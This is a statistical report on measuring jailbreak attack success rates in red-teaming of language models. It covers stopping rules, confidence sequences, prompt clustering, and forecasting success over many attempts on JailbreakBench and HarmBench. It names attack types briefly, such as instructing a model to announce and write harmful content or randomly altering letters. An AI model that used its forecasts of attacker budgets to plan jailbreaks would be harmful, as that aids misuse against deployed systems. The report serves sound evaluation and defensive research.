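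Credible intervals can lose coverage when a test stops at the first success. If θ is 5%, the flat-prior 95% interval contains it in only 81% of such tests, compared with 92% of tests with a fixed 20 attempts. Almost all the misses occur when an attack succeeds within the first four attempts, which puts the whole interval above 5%. The lower limit is therefore unreliable, as it is for the Wilson interval at this rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is still safe here, falling below θ in only about 1% of tests.

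De Heide and Grünwald show the same problem for posterior odds. They simulated experiments testing whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat, and continued each one until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the odds were accurate in the sense that, among results with a given odds ratio, the two hypotheses were true in that ratio. When they set the average height at 1.3 metres, against 1 metre for the old fertiliser, the stated odds were on average too high, though only slightly with a fixed sample size.

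The loss of coverage depends on the prior. In simulations from *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021), 95% credible intervals had about 95% coverage when the prior matched the distribution of true effects, however many times the analysts checked the data. When the prior didn't match, coverage fell to about 60% in one case with five checks. An overly concentrated prior lowered coverage more than a diffuse one, which is a reason for caution when combining a developer's confident prior with a flexible stopping rule.

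### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence keeps its frequentist guarantee however the tester decides to stop. It gives an interval $C_n$ after every attempt, and all of these intervals together must contain θ with the stated probability:

$$\Pr(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every }n\ge 1\mid\theta)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only for one sample size or stopping rule chosen in advance. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the condition above is equivalent to coverage of at least 1 − α at every possible stopping time, including one the tester chooses during testing.

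Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling developed the idea in the 1960s. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, give the version for successes and failures, which uses the Beta-Binomial model. After k successes in n attempts, it keeps every θ that satisfies

$$\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\;\ge\;\alpha\,\frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,b)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood averaged over a Beta(a, b) prior. Dividing both sides by this average and multiplying by the prior density gives an equivalent rule, which keeps θ if its posterior density is at least α times its prior density. With a flat prior and α = 5%, the interval contains every θ with a posterior density of at least 0.05.

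The proof considers all the sequences of results that end when the true θ first drops out of the interval. Under the true θ, each sequence has a probability less than α times its average probability under the prior. These average probabilities add up to at most 1, because none of the sequences is a continuation of another. The chance that the true θ ever drops out is therefore at most α.

With one success in 12 attempts, the flat-prior interval is 0.03% to 48.6%, whether the tester planned 12 attempts or stopped at the first success. Pace and Salvan point out that these intervals obey the likelihood principle because they depend on the data only through the likelihood. A statistician can therefore accept the principle and still have guaranteed coverage.

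The price is a wider interval. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 12 planned attempts is 0.2% to 38.5%, so the confidence sequence is 27% wider. For ten successes in 100 attempts, Clopper-Pearson gives 4.9% to 17.6% and the confidence sequence gives 2.9% to 22.8%, which is 57% wider. In large samples with a flat prior, the limits are approximately

$$\hat\theta\pm\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}\;\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{n}{2\pi\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}}.$$

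The second square root replaces the 1.96 of the normal interval. At an observed rate of 10%, it is 3.3 for 100 attempts and 4.0 for 10,000. The logarithm of n widens the interval so that it stays valid at every later sample size. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives Robbins's formula for normal data, which has a similar term.

Without this extra width, continuous monitoring is unreliable. Pace and Salvan simulated samples of binary results growing from 100 to 4,000 and computed an ordinary 95% interval at each size. In about 42% of the simulations, at least one interval missed θ. For normal data with samples of 10 to 4,000, this happened in 54% of simulations with ordinary intervals and below 4% with Robbins's intervals.

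The guarantee holds for any prior the analyst fixes before seeing the data, as *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) proves in a more general setting. A bad prior widens the interval but can't invalidate its coverage, so an optimistic developer has less influence on the result. After one success in 12, replacing the flat prior with Beta(1, 19) lowers the upper limit of the 95% credible interval from 36.0% to 16.7%, but lowers that of the confidence sequence only from 48.6% to 42.2%.

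Howard, Ramdas and others revived and extended the method. Their *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) includes a one-sided Beta-Binomial version, which truncates the Beta distribution to one side of the rate under test. A one-sided bound suits a developer who wants to stop as soon as the data show that θ is low. A fixed plan needs 29 clean attempts to show with 95% confidence that θ is below 10%. The two-sided confidence sequence with a flat prior needs 69, or 43 if that prior is truncated to rates below each candidate θ. Both sequences need more attempts than the fixed plan, but they let the developer continue after a success instead of starting again. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to declare a rate practically zero, with at most an α chance of ever doing so wrongly.

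### Attackers who learn between attempts

Stopping at the first success doesn't change θ, but θ does change if the tester learns from earlier attempts. Suppose a tester's chance of success is 2% on the first attempt and rises by two points with each attempt, reaching 24% on attempt 12. If the first success comes on attempt 12, the flat-prior posterior gives a 14% chance of success on the next attempt, while the true chance is 26%. Because no single θ describes this test, neither the Beta posterior nor the Beta-Binomial confidence sequence applies unchanged.

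Both problems can occur together. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) trained an attacker over successive rounds and stopped its three runs at round 12. By then, the attacker's prompts had become much less varied and attack success was above its starting level. The paper describes its intervals as nominal, and they are best read as rough indications of uncertainty.

The analyst can still estimate the average success probability over the attempts already made. Each result differs from its own success probability by an amount that averages zero, given everything that came before, which is enough for Robbins's normal-data formula to work. If the analyst tunes the formula in advance for about 12 attempts, one success in 12 gives an upper limit of 52% for that average, slightly above the 48.6% for a constant θ. However, this limit covers only past attempts, and an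 improving attacker's next attempt will have a higher success probability than their average.

A more useful quantity is the probability that a campaign succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. If the team starts each campaign with a fresh attacker and a randomly drawn target, the Beta-Binomial model applies to the number of successful campaigns. *Red-TTT* (2026) reset the learning attacker before each harmful behaviour and compared it with a frozen attacker that made the same number of attempts, which separates the effect of learning from the effect of trying more often. If the attacker instead keeps what it learned from earlier targets, the campaigns aren't independent either.

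With many campaigns, the team can also estimate a separate success rate for the first attempt, the second and so on, using only the campaigns still running at that point. If these rates rise, the attacker is probably learning, but it may be learning even if they fall, because the easiest targets drop out first. With only one campaign, if attempt 12 succeeded, the team can rerun that prompt unchanged 20 times to estimate θ for it. The estimate must exclude the original success, because the team chose the prompt based on that result.

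An algorithm can also use earlier results to choose which prompt to test next, as Kher and colleagues' does. That case is different because each prompt's own θ stays fixed.

### Reporting only the campaigns that succeeded

The claim that undisclosed stopping can't mislead a Bayesian holds only if the team reports every attempt. Suppose the team runs ten campaigns of up to 12 attempts each with a fixed attack. Nine campaigns fail on all 12 attempts, and one succeeds on attempt 12. Reporting only the successful campaign gives a Beta(2, 12) posterior, with a mean of 14%. The full record is one success in 120 attempts, which gives Beta(2, 120), with a mean of 1.6%.

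A reader who knows that the team reports only successful campaigns, but not how many failed, can correct the likelihood by dividing it by the probability of getting into the report:

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)^{11}}{1-(1-\theta)^{12}}.$$

This is highest as θ approaches zero. The report proves that the attack can work, but it can't rule out even a tiny rate.

The average number of attempts per success can mislead in the same way. If θ is 2%, campaigns that succeed within 12 attempts take about six on average, which would suggest a rate of 16%. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) avoids this by including every campaign in its average and counting each failed one at its full budget of five attempts.

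Developers can also bias results in the opposite direction by publishing only tests in which no attack succeeded. If θ is 10%, a test of 20 attempts has a 12% chance of producing no successes, but a developer that commissions five such tests has a 48% chance of getting at least one like this. Publishing only that test would make a weak model look safe, and readers could not detect the selection from a posterior or a confidence sequence computed from it. The only remedy is a complete record, which is easier to check if the team registers each campaign and its budget before the first attempt.

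## Attempts grouped by prompt: JailbreakBench and HarmBench

Red teams often try each prompt several times, because a model that refuses once may comply on the next run. Suppose a team makes ten attempts on each of ten prompts. Eight prompts never succeed, one succeeds three times and one succeeds seven times. The ASR over attempts is 10%, but all ten successes come from two prompts. Another set of ten prompts might have included no prompts like those two, or four of them. The test therefore gives a much less precise estimate of the model's average vulnerability than 100 attempts on 100 different prompts would.

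### The effective number of attempts

Let $\theta_i$ be the success probability of prompt i, and $\bar\theta$ the average over all the prompts that the team could have drawn. One attempt on a random prompt has variance $v=\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)$. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same prompt, their covariance is ρv. The number of successes in m attempts on one prompt then has a variance made up of m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

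$$mv+m(m-1)\rho v = mv\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

If the attempts were independent, the variance would be mv. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how much the correlation multiplies that variance. With ρ = 0.5 and ten attempts per prompt, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 attempts give an estimate about as precise as 100/5.5, or about 18, independent ones would. The usual analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ from the example's counts is 0.51, close to the 0.5 used here.

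Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17.4% for $\bar\theta$. Using 18.2 effective attempts and 1.82 effective successes instead gives 2.6% to 31.3%.

The next table shows the effective number of attempts for several ways of dividing 100 attempts.

| Prompts × attempts on each | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 × 2 | 91 | 67 | 53 |
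| 20 × 5 | 71 | 33 | 22 |
| 10 × 10 | 53 | 18 | 11 |

Making more attempts on the same prompts soon adds little information. As m grows, the effective number of attempts approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ, so even a million attempts on ten prompts with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to at most 20 independent attempts.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the design effect on real evaluation results. Qiu credits the concept to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. The main test used school maths problems made by changing the details of a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's average score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half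 the time.

Qiu estimated a within-template correlation ρ of 0.74 from separate pilot questions. Widening the intervals by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of the design effect, raised coverage to 93%. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated set gave only 85% coverage, because ten templates provide little information about how much templates differ. A red team could also estimate ρ from its earlier tests, although Qiu warns that a value measured on one model may not hold for another.

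A tester who rewords one jailbreak ten times produces data with the same structure as the maths problems. The correlation can also be small. Qiu's typical value for programming tasks from the same code repository was 0.037, at which ten tasks per repository would increase the variance by only a third.

### These prompts or new prompts

The design effect applies when the team wants to know about new prompts like those it tested. If it only cares about the ten prompts in the test, the luck of drawing them doesn't matter. The remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of attempts on each prompt, and the variance of the ASR splits accordingly. For K prompts with m attempts each,

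$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \underbrace{\frac{\rho v}{K}}_{\text{which prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac{(1-\rho)v}{Km}}_{\text{which responses}}.$$

With ρ = 0.5 and ten attempts on each of ten prompts, the first term is 0.05v and the second is 0.005v. The variance includes both terms when the estimate is for new prompts but only the second when it is for these ten, so the same data give a variance 11 times as large for new prompts. At an ASR of 10%, the standard error is 7.0 percentage points for new prompts and 2.1 points for these ten.

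For the ten tested prompts, the grouped design is more precise than 100 independent draws, which would give a standard error of 3.0 points, because testing every prompt equally often removes the chance that the sample contains too many easy prompts.

A developer who reruns a fixed prompt set after a patch can reasonably estimate the vulnerability rate for those prompts alone. A deployer needs the wider interval if attackers will write their own prompts, though even that interval applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the ones tested.

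### The hierarchical Beta-Binomial model

The model from the earlier sections has one θ. The hierarchical version gives each prompt its own rate and uses a Beta distribution to describe how the rates vary:

$$\theta_i\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad k_i\mid\theta_i\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(m,\theta_i).$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of successes on prompt i. After averaging over the unknown $\theta_i$, $k_i$ follows the Beta-Binomial distribution used in the background section to predict future attempts.

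The two parameters also determine the correlation. After a success on a new prompt, its posterior is Beta(α + 1, β), so the next attempt on it succeeds with probability (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). After a failure, that probability is α/(α + β + 1). For two results that are each 0 or 1 with the same average, the correlation equals the difference between these probabilities:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

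A correlation of 0.5 therefore means α + β = 1, and an average rate of 10% makes the distribution Beta(0.1, 0.9). A new prompt has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. Its chance on the second is 55% if the first succeeded and 5% if it failed. Under this distribution, 62% of prompts have a rate below 1% and about 8% have a rate above 50%.

If α and β are known, the usual update gives a tested prompt's success rate the posterior Beta(α + $k_i$, β + m − $k_i$), whose mean lies between the prompt's observed ASR and the average for all prompts. The table gives posterior means after ten attempts for three priors.

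| Successes in ten attempts | Beta(0.1, 0.9) | Beta(2, 18) | Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 28% | 17% | 33% |
| 7 | 65% | 30% | 67% |

Beta(0.1, 0.9) and Beta(2, 18) both have a mean of 10%. But Beta(2, 18) describes prompts with similar success rates, where attempts on the same prompt have a correlation of only about 0.05. Under this prior, most of the seven successes would be due to luck, so the estimate moves much closer to 10%.

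Prompts share information because the analyst learns α and β from all of them. A prompt that never succeeds makes low rates more plausible for the others, and two prompts with very different results make large differences more plausible. If the analyst fixes the prior in advance, as in the last column, one prompt's results don't affect the estimates for the others. Ten separate flat priors also add 20 imaginary attempts, ten of them successes, which raises the average over the ten prompts in the example from 10% to 17%.

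The bias also appears in real results. In one test by Llewellyn and colleagues, an attack succeeded on 4% of attempts, with 25 attempts per prompt, but a model with a separate flat prior for each prompt estimated the success rate at 7%.

The simplest way to estimate α and β is to choose the pair that makes the observed counts most probable and treat it as known. This ignores the uncertainty in the estimates, which is large with only ten prompts. A full Bayesian analysis accounts for this uncertainty by placing priors on α and β and averaging over their joint posterior, usually by simulation. Doing so matters most for statements about new prompts. A Bayesian model of this kind also performed better in the clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, described earlier.

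### JailbreakBench: a posterior for every prompt

Kher and colleagues tested gpt-4o-mini on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public set of topics that a model should generally refuse. Each prompt used a simple attack, telling the model to write the harmful content and to begin with a sentence announcing it. The model's settings were random enough to produce different responses to the same prompt. The researchers counted responses that opened with a refusal phrase as refusals, and checked the rest by hand to make sure they were relevant and not refusals.

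Giving each prompt an independent Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior produces 100 separate posteriors, with no information shared between prompts, so the analysis describes these 100 prompts and not harmful requests in general. The formulas use the refusal rate, $1-\theta_i$.

Kher and colleagues summarized the 100 posteriors by the average rate, the rate for the worst prompt, and the number of prompts that meet a threshold. For the first two, the analyst draws one value of $\theta_i$ from each posterior, records the average and the largest value, and repeats this 10,000 times. The sampling takes less than a second and requires no further attempts on the model.

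Let $g_i$ be the posterior probability that prompt $i$ meets the standard, for example that the model refuses it more than 95% of the time. The threshold count, which is the number of prompts that meet the standard, is a sum of independent yes-or-no results with probabilities $g_i$, so it has an exact distribution. Its mean is $\sum g_i$ and its variance is $\sum g_i(1-g_i)$.

These summaries can differ greatly. Over all the stored responses, the model refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95% of the time. Yet the posterior probability was 0.9 that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that prompt would succeed on nearly every attempt. An average over the 100 prompts would barely reflect this, because one prompt can change it by at most one percentage point.

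A result like that requires at least one prompt that the model almost never refused. Under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, if a prompt gets no refusals in 50 attempts, there is an 85% probability that its refusal rate is below 2%. With no refusals in 100 attempts, the probability is 96%. The responses were not necessarily dangerous, because the judging separated refusals from relevant answers without grading how harmful the answers were.

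The worst-prompt summary can be misleading when there are few attempts per prompt. Suppose a team makes ten attempts on each of 100 prompts and all 1,000 fail. With separate Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors, the posterior median for the highest $\theta_i$ is still about 30%, because each posterior has a long right tail and the maximum is the largest of 100 draws. A hierarchical model would give a much lower figure because it pools data across prompts, and the failures on the other 99 prompts are evidence that high rates are rare. Kher and colleagues name the assumption of independent prompts as a main limitation and suggest hierarchical modelling as future work.

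They also compared the posterior with a single run per prompt at the least random setting. On JailbreakBench, this run's average refusal rate was above the posterior's 95% credible interval. The run also refused far more prompts than the model could plausibly refuse more than 95% of the time. This second comparison is less informative, because a prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time will usually be refused in a single run, even though its refusal rate is well below 95%.

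### Choosing the next prompt to test

Separate posteriors let the team direct attempts to the prompts where they are most useful. After every attempt, Kher and colleagues' greedy algorithm calculates how much one more result on each prompt is expected to reduce the variance of the threshold count, then tries the prompt with the largest expected reduction. Because the choice depends only on earlier results, it doesn't change the posteriors, for the same reason a non-informative stopping rule doesn't. But the pooled ASR is no longer a fair average, because some prompts contribute many more attempts than others. The team should average the prompts' estimated rates instead.

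To test the algorithm, the researchers stored at least 100 responses per prompt and repeatedly simulated sampling from this pool. At the 95% refusal threshold, the algorithm saved no attempts on JailbreakBench compared with trying the prompts in turn. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it reached the same accuracy with 54% to 84% fewer attempts.

The threshold matters because a few refusals can be enough to establish that a prompt's refusal rate is above a lower threshold but not a higher one. After ten refusals in ten attempts, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives a 97% probability that the refusal rate is above 80%, but only 70% that it is above 95%. With the lower threshold, the algorithm can leave that prompt and concentrate on the few uncertain ones. With the higher threshold, nearly all the prompts remain uncertain, so the algorithm has little reason to pick one over another.

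This also explains why the choice of prior changed the JailbreakBench count so much in the earlier section on priors. To reach a 95% probability that the refusal rate is above 95%, a prompt needs 38 refusals in a row under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 58 under the flat prior. Kher and colleagues stopped that comparison at an average of five attempts per prompt. The greedy algorithm didn't help, since the counts under the different priors still differed by about 70 prompts. At an average of two attempts per prompt, the algorithm had tried only 51% of the prompts, so the estimates for the rest came entirely from the prior.

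With the greedy algorithm, five attempts per prompt reduced the disagreement between priors to about three prompts or fewer on each of the other three benchmarks, which had fewer prompts near the threshold. A red team can therefore estimate the number of moderately weak prompts from a small sample, but it can't certify many prompts as almost invulnerable without dozens of attempts on each or a well-supported prior.

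### HarmBench: predicting success over many attempts

If an attacker can try each request hundreds of times, the relevant figure is ASR@N. Feng and colleagues predict it from a smaller test with a method called SABER.

If the rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the Beta-Binomial probability of no successes, so

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

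Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The exact expression holds for every N, and the approximation is good for large N.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations, which gives an average rate of 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. If every request had that rate, at least one of 100 attempts on a request would almost always succeed.

| Attempts per request, N | ASR@N if rates follow Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if every rate is 9.1% |
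|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% |

The difference is large because success rates vary between requests. Easy requests succeed early and raise the average rate, while the requests that remain after 100 failures have much lower rates. When the number of attempts N is large, multiplying it by ten reduces the share of unbroken requests by about 60%, since $10^{-0.4} \approx 0.40$.

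The exponent α therefore measures how quickly the unbroken share falls as attempts increase. With α = 0.16, ten times as many attempts reduce that share by 31%, and with α = 0.81 they reduce it by 85%. One passage of the paper has this relationship backwards, describing risk as rising quickly when α is small, but under the formula risk rises faster when α is larger.

Attacks can change rank as the number of attempts, N, grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, the ADV-LLM attack had a fitted average success rate of 27% on the first attempt, compared with 15% for an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals. The random attack overtook ADV-LLM at 15 attempts and reached 93% after 1,000, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted values of α, 0.37 for the random attack and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, are consistent with this reversal.

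### The test of SABER

Feng and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. They combined three attacks, two target models and two judges into 12 test cases, and ran 10,000 attempts on each request in every case so they could measure ASR@1000 accurately. They then drew 100 of these attempts per request, fitted the statistical model to that smaller sample, and predicted ASR@1000.

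To fit α and β, they maximised the probability of all K request counts together:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{B(\alpha+k_i,\;\beta+n-k_i)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

Calculating an ASR for each request and fitting a Beta distribution to those values would be easier, but it would treat each ASR as the true rate, which is a serious error when there are few attempts per request.

Their main predictor uses the observed ASR@n as a starting point and takes only the exponent from the fitted model:

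$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

SABER's average absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that puts each request's observed rate into $1-(1-\theta)^N$. The abstract gives the same figures. The introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 reported errors average 1.66.

The baseline does badly because it treats a request with no successes as unbreakable. A request with a success rate of 0.2% per attempt has an 82% chance of failing the first 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The fitted distribution allows for such requests.

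SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, for the random text attack on GPT-4.1-mini with a general language model as judge. It predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues note that SABER underestimates more often than it overestimates, which is more dangerous for a developer relying on the forecast.

The main test used 15,900 attempts per case, far more than most teams could make with expert attackers. Some smaller tests also worked well. In one, ten attempts per request predicted ASR@50 to within 0.25 points, though this still took 1,590 attempts across 159 requests. Feng and colleagues found that spreading a fixed total budget over many requests, with a moderate number of attempts on each, usually gave the best results. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts and rates drawn from Beta(0.4, 4), about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate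 of α. With fewer requests, the analyst learns little about how the rates vary.

Feng and colleagues released a Python package that makes these predictions from the number of successes and attempts for each request. It also estimates how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR@N.

### The shape of the distribution near zero

At large N, the prediction depends on requests with attack success rates around 1/N or lower, since attackers have already broken most of the others. A test with 10 or 100 attempts per request provides only indirect evidence about rates near 0.1%, so estimates in that range rely on the Beta distribution's assumed shape, a density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}$ near zero.

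Alternatively, some requests may never succeed, perhaps because a filter blocks them. Suppose 20% of requests have a success rate of exactly zero and the rest follow Beta(0.62, 4.84). This mixture gives the same ASRs as Beta(0.4, 4) for one attempt (9%) and ten attempts (41%). But it gives 68% instead of 74% for 100 attempts, and 77% instead of 89% for 1,000. With more attempts, the mixture's ASR approaches 80%, while the Beta distribution's approaches 100%. It would be hard to tell the two models apart using only ten attempts per request.

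Feng and colleagues discuss this kind of mixture and test whether the plain Beta distribution fits their data. It passed in nine of the 12 cases. They attribute the poor fits to borderline test results or to too many requests with rates near 0% or 100%. In the case that failed most clearly, the prediction was only 2.3 points too low. In their data, the Beta distribution therefore works fairly well for predicting up to ten times as many attempts as were tested. These results give much weaker support for using it to predict a million attempts, or for applying it to a new defence that blocks some requests completely.

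Uncertainty estimates for ASR@N are also harder to correct afterwards. Qiu measured the share of maths problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, which is the same statistic with correct answers in place of successful attacks. For the set with ten templates, widening the interval by the design effect gave 76% coverage for this statistic and 93% for the average over single attempts.

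### Prompts that resemble each other

So far, this report has treated different prompts as independent draws from one distribution, but real prompt sets often contain near-copies, such as the same trick with a different topic. To look for this, Llewellyn and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and checked whether these lists formed clusters. On their scale, 0.5 means no clustering and values near 1 mean strong clustering. The three parts of HarmBench they examined scored from 0.61 to 0.66. Four attack sets from Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, scored from 0.73 to 0.88.

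Their model groups prompts with similar meanings and gives each group one success rate, with a flat prior. It considers many groupings, with different numbers of groups, and gives more weight to those that make the observed successes more probable. Larger groups therefore get more weight when similar prompts succeed at similar rates, and smaller groups get more when they don't. The model then averages the group rates, weighting each group equally.

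Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on the four Garak sets, which have 36 to 64 prompts each, using two small language models and 25 attempts per prompt. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The grouped model reduced the average prediction error on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. For HarmBench, they measured how similar the prompts were but did not run the attacks, so these gains may not carry over to it.

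The largest improvement was for prompts that ask for raw terminal control codes. For one model, the ordinary ASR was 31% (interval 22% to 40%), while the grouped estimate was 26% (24% to 28%). The grouped interval is narrower, even with fewer independent prompts, because it describes the average over the groups in this test, which 25 attempts per prompt can estimate precisely. It doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of groups, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

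Weighting groups equally also changes the quantity being estimated. If a set has 30 copies of a successful trick and one copy each of ten tricks that fail, the average over prompts is 75% and the average over groups is 9%. The group average is better for estimating what share of the kinds of trick work, while the prompt average is better if attackers use the tricks in about the same proportions as the test. Grouping can also depend on judgement. In the control-code example, human labels gave an estimate of 20%, which is below the whole interval from the automatic grouping.

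*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general framework of hierarchical Bayesian models for evaluations with a nested structure and costly tests. For example, attempts may be grouped by prompt, prompts by category of harm, and categories within a larger evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software fits such models to logs from Inspect, a tool for running AI evaluations. The analyst must still decide which levels matter and check that the model fits. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical Bayesian models to compare full runs of 2,000 trials with shortened versions of the same runs.

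An extra level can matter even when the prompts look different. Suppose the ten prompts in the opening example came from five categories, two from each. If attempts on different prompts in the same category have a correlation of 0.2, and attempts on the same prompt still have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the ASR is

$$v\left(\frac{0.2}{5}+\frac{0.5-0.2}{10}+\frac{1-0.5}{100}\right)=0.075v.$$

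The 100 attempts then provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, instead of 18. Adding more prompts from the same five categories could never raise this number above 25, so a team that wants to generalise to other kinds of harm has to test more categories.

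## Six successes in 20 against one in 20: comparing two models

Suppose a red team makes 20 independent attempts on each of two models. Six succeed against model A and one against model B, so the ASRs over attempts are 30% and 5%. Under flat priors, the posterior probability that A has the higher θ is 97.8%. Fisher's exact test, the usual frequentist test for two small counts, gives a p-value of 0.09, which many readers would call inconclusive. The two results disagree less than they seem to.

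### The posterior probability

The posteriors are Beta(7, 15) for $\theta_A$ and Beta(2, 20) for $\theta_B$. If $\theta_A$ were known to equal x, the probability that $\theta_B$ is higher would be the probability of at most one success in 21 attempts at rate x:

$$(1-x)^{21}+21x(1-x)^{20}=(1-x)^{20}(1+20x).$$

Averaging this over the posterior for $\theta_A$ gives

$$\Pr(\theta_B>\theta_A)=\frac{B(7,35)+20\,B(8,35)}{B(7,15)}=0.0052+0.0172=0.0224.$$

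The probability that A is more vulnerable is therefore 97.8%. Separate Jeffreys priors give 98.4%, and Haldane priors give 99.0%.

### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's test starts from the hypothesis that both models have the same θ. It also takes the total of seven successes as given. Under that hypothesis, any seven of the 40 attempts are equally likely to be the successful ones, whatever θ is. There are 18,643,560 ways to choose seven attempts from 40. Model B has no successes in 77,520 of them and exactly one in 775,200, so

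$$\Pr(\text{B has at most one})=\frac{77{,}520+775{,}200}{18{,}643{,}560}=4.6\%.$$

This is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided test also counts results at least as extreme in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 9.1% because the samples are equal in size.

### Why the two answers differ

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Fisher, two-sided | 9.1% |
| Fisher, one-sided | 4.6% |
| Fisher, one-sided, counting half of the observed result (mid-P) | 2.5% |
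| Posterior probability that B is more vulnerable, flat priors | 2.2% |

The first two rows of the table address different questions. The posterior probability concerns only one direction, so the one-sided p-value is the fairer comparison. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, defends one-sided tests when the analyst is sure the two rates differ at least slightly and neither direction is the default. This usually applies to two different models, which almost never have exactly the same θ.

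The next step comes from the conservatism of Fisher's test. Seven successes can split between the models in only eight ways, so the p-value moves in large jumps. A 7–0 split has a two-sided p-value of 0.8% and a 6–1 split has 9.1%, with nothing between them. A 5% threshold therefore works as a 0.8% threshold whenever the total is seven. If both models had a θ of 17.5%, Fisher's test would be significant at the 5% level in only 2.2% of comparisons across all totals. Calling either model worse whenever the posterior probability that it is worse reached 97.5% would give a difference in 5.0% of comparisons.

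Altham found in 1969 that Fisher's one-sided p-value is a posterior probability under a peculiar pair of priors, which here are Beta(0, 1) for $\theta_A$ and Beta(1, 0) for $\theta_B$, both improper. They add an imaginary failure to A's record and an imaginary success to B's, which makes the models look more alike. The posteriors, Beta(6, 15) and Beta(2, 19), also give the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for A and upper limit for B. If B had been the model with six successes, the priors would have to be swapped, so they can't describe anyone's beliefs before the test.

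Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to condition on the total number of successes, as Fisher's exact test does. A red team fixes the number of attempts, not the number of successes. Gelman (2009), in *What is the Bayesian counterpart to the so-called Fisher exact test?*, calls the test "an exact solution to a problem you'll never see" and prefers to compare two independent binomials. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, argues that critics of the test refuse to accept the case for conditioning on the totals and are uncritically attached to fixed significance levels. Part of that case is that the total gives little information about which rate is higher, and by symmetry it gives none when the samples are equal in size and the priors are identical. But conditioning also discards the other information in the total, which makes the p-value so coarse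 that it is a serious drawback with only 20 attempts per model.

### Sampling the difference and the ratio

The sign of the difference has an exact formula, but its size is easier to simulate. Bowyer and colleagues draw samples from both posteriors to get intervals for the difference and the odds ratio. The same method gives an interval for the plain ratio of the two rates, which is easier to interpret. The steps are:

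1. Draw a value of $\theta_A$ from Beta(7, 15) and a value of $\theta_B$ from Beta(2, 20).
2. Record the difference $\theta_A-\theta_B$ and the ratio $\theta_A/\theta_B$.
3. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of each list.

The share of draws with a positive difference estimates the 97.8% probability. The example code uses 2,000 draws, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Using 100,000 draws lowers the error to 0.05 points and still takes well under a second.

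The difference has a posterior mean of 22.7 points and a 95% credible interval from about half a point to 45 points. The ratio's interval runs from 1.03 to 28. The team can therefore be fairly confident that A is worse, but can't tell whether it is slightly worse or many times worse. The standard deviation of the difference is 11 points, so zero is about two standard deviations below the mean. That makes the sign look settled, but the interval also extends about two standard deviations above the mean.

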